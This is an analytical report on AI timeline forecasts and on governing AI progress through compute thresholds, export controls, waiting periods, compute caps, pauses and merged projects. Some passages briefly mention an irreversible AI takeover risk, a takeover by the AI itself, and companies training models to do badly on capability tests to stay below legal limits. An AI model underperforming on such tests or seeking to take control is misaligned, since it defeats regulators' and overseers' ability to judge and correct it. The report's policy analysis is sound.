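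Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were bad. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he warns against reducing such a wide range to one date. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he still thought such AI was likely a decade away.

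Epoch AI's current work is mostly about inputs to AI progress. It found, for example, that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, a finding that 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists among its sources. Epoch AI has also published a model that extrapolates inputs to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default settings gave a median of 2036, but they extended historical trends and did not represent the staff's overall view. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his date for the full automation of remote work.

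The latest dates in the comparison come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. The experts' median moves to roughly the late 2050s if the 20% chance that this does not happen by 2100 is included.

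| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date | Assumption about inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Mid-2028 in April 2026, slightly earlier in August | Compute and staff keep growing, though more slowly in later years, and AI adds research labour |
| Ord | AI that transforms the world | 2038 | Gains from growing compute weaken from 2027 |
| Epoch AI's older model | Transformative AI | 2036 | Historical input trends continue |
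| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | Each panellist makes their own |

Input growth explains only part of the spread in forecasts. If slower growth in compute stretched Kokotajlo's doubling time from five months to ten, his simple calculation would give early 2030 instead of spring 2028. The remaining difference from Ord's 2038 must come mainly from what counts as arrival and how much capability it requires. For example, a company could replace its programmers with AI years before AI outperforms professionals in every office job.

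The panel's near-term forecasts look too slow. Its experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. They also expected it to reach eight hours by about 2030. That is 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, which implies a doubling time of about three years, compared with a few months recently. This is a reason to move the panel's time-horizon dates earlier. It is weaker evidence for moving the AGI dates, because the panel defined AGI much more broadly.

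### Where extrapolation goes wrong

A forecaster who watches only public results may keep extending the trend from small projects after a laboratory has broken it. In October 2015, the former German champion Franz-Josef Dickhut beat the Go program Zen three games to one, which seemed to confirm that humans were still ahead. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in private that month, but the public learned of it only in January, as the International Go Federation's *Deep Learning Takes Computer Go to the Professional Level* recounts. Until then, the public results were accurate for small projects but no longer described the best program.

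The opposite error is to extend a period of rising budgets too far. The cost of training leading models has grown 3.5-fold a year. If that continued for ten years, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $275 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Several forecasters in 2018 and 2019 made the mistake of ending the trend too early. A better method is to take a range of years in which growth might slow and calculate the result for each. Lifland and colleagues do something like this with revenue, their other new indicator. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they assumed current growth of only five- to sevenfold a year because they expected it to slow soon.

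Benchmarks become less reliable for forecasting when laboratories train for the abilities being tested. Ord points out that reinforcement learning works mainly where a computer can check the answer, so scores on such tasks are now a weaker guide to performance on other tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real tasks AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* implied. Staff choose which tasks to give to AI, so such data may also reflect their habits. Naam's objection is still relevant to METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic, because that finding rests on well-specified tests.

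Skill at checkable tasks may still be enough to speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. In that case, a forecaster who treats a coding benchmark as a measure of general ability will expect economic change too soon. Forecasters may also miss the acceleration in research if they dismiss the benchmark because the economy looks normal.

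## Governing the pace through compute, staff and funding

Most forecasts of AI progress assume that nobody slows it down on purpose. Governments could do so by limiting the inputs, and companies could choose to hold back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is the easiest input to limit. Inspectors can find a large cluster because it fills buildings and draws as much power as a town. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, and officials can count them. The industry also depends on very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

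Ideas and people are much harder to control. Anyone can copy a published method for free, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them. Governments can't remove that knowledge, though they can fund researchers or refuse them visas.

Control over chips works only for projects that need a lot of them. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, and a regulator could find that many. No inspector would notice a project like the Stratego program Ataraxos, which trained on 16 H100s for a week.

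### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of new models above this threshold have had to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds.

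The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill originally barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of the bill's two sponsors published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but a Republican president can still veto what they pass.

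None of these laws limits how much compute a company may use. They can slow progress only indirectly, by adding work before a release or by alerting officials to a danger. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index kept rising by about 14 points a year after the European and Californian requirements began, so any effect was too small to show up in the index.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date, and whether it should rise or fall depends on which models the regulator wants to cover. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a regulator who wants to keep covering every model at a given level of capability must cut the threshold by two-thirds each year. Training compute at the leading laboratories grows about fivefold a year, so a regulator who wants to cover only the leaders must raise the threshold at that rate. The table assumes a starting threshold of 10²⁶ operations that suits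 both purposes.

| Years later | Threshold that follows a level of capability | Threshold that follows the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and the lower one is below the EU's. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed federal law that would override state rules for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Bigger clusters cause the opposite problem, since xAI's Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days at 40% of its peak speed.

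Distillation further weakens compute thresholds, because it can make a small model far more capable than other models trained with the same amount of compute. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, a rule about training does not restrict the people who run the model.

To revise compute thresholds in time, an agency must be able to change them without a new law. The European Commission can, but in California a state department must recommend updates each year and the legislature has to adopt them. The agency also needs to know how fast algorithms improve. Published estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability range from 1.5-fold to 60-fold. Over three years, an agency could justify cutting a threshold by a factor of about three at the low rate and 216,000 at the high one. Only confidential data on the compute and test results of many models could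 narrow that range.

Revenue thresholds are easier to keep up to date, but they miss well-funded laboratories with no customers, such as Safe Superintelligence. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, though a company that wants to stay below a limit could train its models to do badly on them.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls limit compute for training, experiments and run-time use, but they don't restrict China's researchers or their ideas. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead partly to the controls. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the company cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main chip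 designer, has 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in the controls. The United States would have had some lead even without them, since Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are American.

The best evidence that compute affects pace comes from comparing the gap in compute with the gap in results. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, although the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute. The think tank IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The budget formula gives a similar lead of ln 16 / ln 15, or 1.02 years. IFP attributes the shortfall from its estimate, about six and a half months, to distillation from American models. If that is right,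 distillation has roughly halved the lead that compute would otherwise give American laboratories.

The result depends on the ratio of 16. Parrack compares one leading American laboratory with a Chinese counterpart and finds an advantage of about 3.5-fold. With that ratio, the formula gives a lead of less than six months. This is shorter than the observed lag, so distillation is not needed to explain why the lag is so short. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without export controls, so neither ratio measures the controls' effect.

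Chinese laboratories can also get around the compute controls by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in other countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Closing these routes would not stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards, such as hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see the code a model writes and many of its actions, and Chinese laboratories can train on those.

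Members of both parties want to tighten the controls through the year-end defence bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), thinks Congress may act before the new members arrive. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip bills that Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Critics doubt that the policy can work. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the 2022 measures sweeping and unilateral, and says the race has many losers and no winners.

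Even a perfect embargo would add to China's lag gradually. If China relied on Huawei alone, the fall in Huawei's share from 4% to 2% would double the gap in compute. By the formula, that would add ln 2 / ln 15 years, or about three months, to the lag.

### Public computing and visas

Governments can also provide more of the resources that AI research needs. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, is a programme to give researchers access to computing and data. CSET recommended that it teach skills as well as provide computing power, and warned that concentrating the largest budgets in a few research centres could create an oligopoly and shrink the pool of talent.

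A public cluster would let universities make many more independent attempts at new innovations, though it will not bring them level with the leading laboratories. Eight H100 chips would have been enough for many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and a cluster of 10,000 could run 1,250 projects of that size at once. Academics usually publish what they find, so the large laboratories would benefit too. Public computing would therefore probably speed up the whole field a little rather than narrow the gap between universities and those laboratories.

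Visa rules mostly change which country researchers work in, which speeds up the field only if they get more done there. In September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for one year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, which employers use to bring in skilled workers. A laboratory that offers researchers millions of dollars can easily afford this, but it may equal a university group's computing budget for a year. The charge therefore pushes foreign researchers towards the richest companies or away from the United States.

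### Proposals to slow development

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. It proposes no cap on compute, staff or funding, so it would not limit any of them until governments had the tools and decided to use them.

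Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace with government support, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not ask for a halt to training, and he thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the risks from the weak models of the time. He argued that an extra year or two for work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) could now greatly reduce the danger.

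Amodei called for legislation at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He prefers limits on capability to limits on compute. Regulators would block any model above a certain capability level unless its safety had improved to match, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he does not propose specific levels.

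According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It will also try a 14-day waiting period. Small-scale research continues.

Rodriguez recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Further incidents led to another pause in September and a cancelled release. Parrack estimates that failed runs, forced pauses and the cancellation delayed at least one laboratory, OpenAI, by weeks to months. He concludes that a steadier pace might add little or no time overall if it avoided such setbacks.

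The proposals differ mainly in which inputs they hold back:

| Measure | What it holds back | What keeps growing | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Training of its most advanced models | Chips on order, knowledge of algorithms | Weeks to months, with other setbacks |
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | One pretraining run and some capability staff | Chips, small experiments, use of AI assistants | 2–3 days |
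| 14-day waiting period | The newest model's help with research | Compute and help from older models | 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | The same, for longer | The same | 2 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | Training, experiments and AI assistants | Total chips, human staff, sales to customers | 1 year |

The last four estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which favours a much stronger slowdown, and are based on its own model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) measures the waiting periods by the delay to full automation of AI research, but the postponement by the delay to dangerous capabilities. He thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low. Even so, postponing the run by six weeks delays those capabilities by only a small fraction of that time, because the laboratory keeps improving its methods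 while the run waits.

A waiting period slows progress more as AI does more of the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) infers that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled (with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible). If this gain of 0.7 doubles every five months, the rate Kokotajlo assumes for programmers, a model 75 days older provides 71% of the gain, and progress falls from 1.7 to 1.5 times the unaided rate, or by 12%. If AI's contribution were many times larger, the same wait would cut the pace by nearly 29%. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a wait of about nine months, which on the same assumptions would slow progress by roughly 30% now and 70% once AI's contribution is that much larger. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little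 reason to oppose such a rule, since on their view it would barely slow progress.

The cap on compute is the strongest measure in the table. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research. Capping that share at 15% would cut it to less than a quarter. By the budget formula, shrinking training runs by the same factor would set the company back about six months. The company would also run fewer experiments and AI assistants, which would slow its search for better algorithms, so a total delay of a year is plausible.

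The company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs by purpose, and an independent auditor would check the sorting. Sorting is difficult because much safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests setting aside perhaps 25% of compute for safety work and publishing nearly all of that work's results and code. Companies would then have less reason to use this share to improve their models, because their rivals would get the research for free.

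The AI Futures Project acknowledges that any cap at a constant percentage gains most of the time early, while models are relatively weak, even though time is most valuable when they are strong enough to be dangerous and to help with safety research. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, nevertheless thinks the industry should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down later when it matters most. Some members of the AI Futures Project agree with starting a strong slowdown immediately, while others consider it neutral or only slightly good.

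Voluntary limits are fragile because a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits would need a measure of intelligence that both the companies and a regulator accept.

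A national limit raises the same problem between countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A cap would preserve more of the American lead than a halt would. If it cut American research compute by three quarters and Chinese laboratories changed nothing, an advantage of 16 to one would fall to about four to one. By the formula, the lead from compute would shrink from twelve months to six. Chinese laboratories would also have fewer new American models to learn from, so the real loss could be smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1–2%, but that figure cannot apply to a cap this strict.

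### The overhang argument

If training stops while chips and algorithms keep improving, unused potential accumulates, which is called an overhang. When training resumes, a laboratory can use all of it at once, and progress may jump. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could produce a lot of this "dry tinder" and lead to very fast acceleration if the agreement broke down.

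The size of the jump depends on what grows during the pause. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year. The table shows the result for four rates of growth during the pause, assuming that all large training runs stop for two years and then resume at once, that capability depends only on effective compute, and that growth afterwards returns to 13.5-fold a year. It ignores the months that the first new run takes.

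| Yearly growth of available compute during the pause | Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency during the pause | Effective compute after two years | Progress made up at once | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 182-fold | 2.0 years | None |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 14-fold | 1.0 year | 1.0 year |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |
| None | None | Unchanged | None | 2.0 years |

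In the top row, the pause delays the next model by two years and has no effect on later ones. Society then has to absorb two years of progress in a single release. This would be a jump for anybody who had to prepare for the new model, though not by AI Impacts' measure, because the record only returns to its old trend.

The middle rows are more realistic for a pause that covers the whole industry. Companies would have less reason to build data centres if they could not train larger models in them. Researchers could not test ideas at full scale, which matters if the most valuable methods help mainly at that scale. A pause by a single company is closer to the top row, because its rivals keep buying chips and its suppliers keep improving them. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before it announced its postponement, according to UA.News. That would pay for about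 two years of compute at its recent rate of spending. Over six weeks, though, even full growth raises effective compute by only 35%.

Automated research strengthens the argument. In the top row, a laboratory has 20 times as many chips when it resumes. If AI systems do the research, the laboratory can run 20 times as many of them and 20 times as many experiments. With the Stockfish constant for extra effort, λ = 0.392, algorithms would at first improve about three times as fast as they would have at the same level of capability without the pause. Progress after the restart could then overshoot the old trend.

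Supporters of a pause reply that the time may be worth having even if progress later catches up completely, provided that safety researchers use it well. Those researchers can study existing models throughout the pause, and the extra chips can serve customers or run safety experiments. Supporters also argue that an agreement can end gradually. If it let laboratories raise effective compute no more than 20-fold in the first year after the pause, the 182-fold increase in the top row would take about a year and nine months to use up.

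But a gradual restart requires the agreement to hold, and the AI Futures Project worries most about its collapse. To deter countries from breaking out of the agreement, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which it considers less important for a slowdown within one country because that would last a year or so at most. A simpler precaution is to limit chip production as well as use, which would move the outcome towards the bottom row but also deprive customers of computing they could have used safely.

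### One large project or several

A few AI projects are easier to monitor than many, because evaluators with employee-level access need time to learn how each company works, and few people can do the job. If a country has only one project, that project also has no domestic rival to race.

The number of projects affects the total risk even if each one meets the same standard. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which regulators allow each company a risk of roughly 1% a month of an irreversible AI takeover. If the risks are independent, the total risk over 18 months would be 17% with one company at that limit, 42% with three and 84% with ten. This favours concentration only if the merged project is no more dangerous than each of the original ones. A regulator could also get the benefit without a merger by setting a limit for the whole industry and dividing it among the companies.

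Merged AI projects have been proposed both to speed progress up and to bring it under control. In 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the *Multinational AGI Consortium*, a joint international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI.

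A national project would gain less time than its size suggests. Suppose the leading laboratory has a tenth of American AI compute and the project takes over all of it. With ten times the compute, the project would gain ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about ten months, and 17 months if all algorithmic gains depend on scale. It would have to take these chips away from customers and other research. A merger of three equal laboratories would gain five to eight months by the same arithmetic. It would also end their duplicated experiments, though laboratories with different methods and managers would probably lose some of the gained time while they merged.

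Adding China's compute to all of America's would increase the total by only a ninth, which is worth about two weeks of progress. A joint international laboratory would therefore do little to speed up progress, but it makes sense as a way to end a race, since neither side would have to fear that the other was ahead. Its members would have to share methods that each now guards and trust each other not to run a second laboratory in secret.

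The main argument against one large project is that whoever controlled it could use it to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI among the dangers of rapid progress, along with a takeover by the AI itself. They recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Spreading out data centres conflicts with the aim of having fewer sites to inspect.

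A single project would also lose a source of criticism. Competitors have an interest in exposing each other's failures, and employees who object to one company's conduct can now find work at another. Governments tend to classify projects of military value, which would keep outside researchers from checking any claim that the project was safe. Openness could replace some of this scrutiny, and the international agreement that the AI Futures Project favours would require laboratories to publish all of their AI research. But publication also makes it easier for others to catch up, so the agreement would have to control chips well enough to stop outsiders from using the research.
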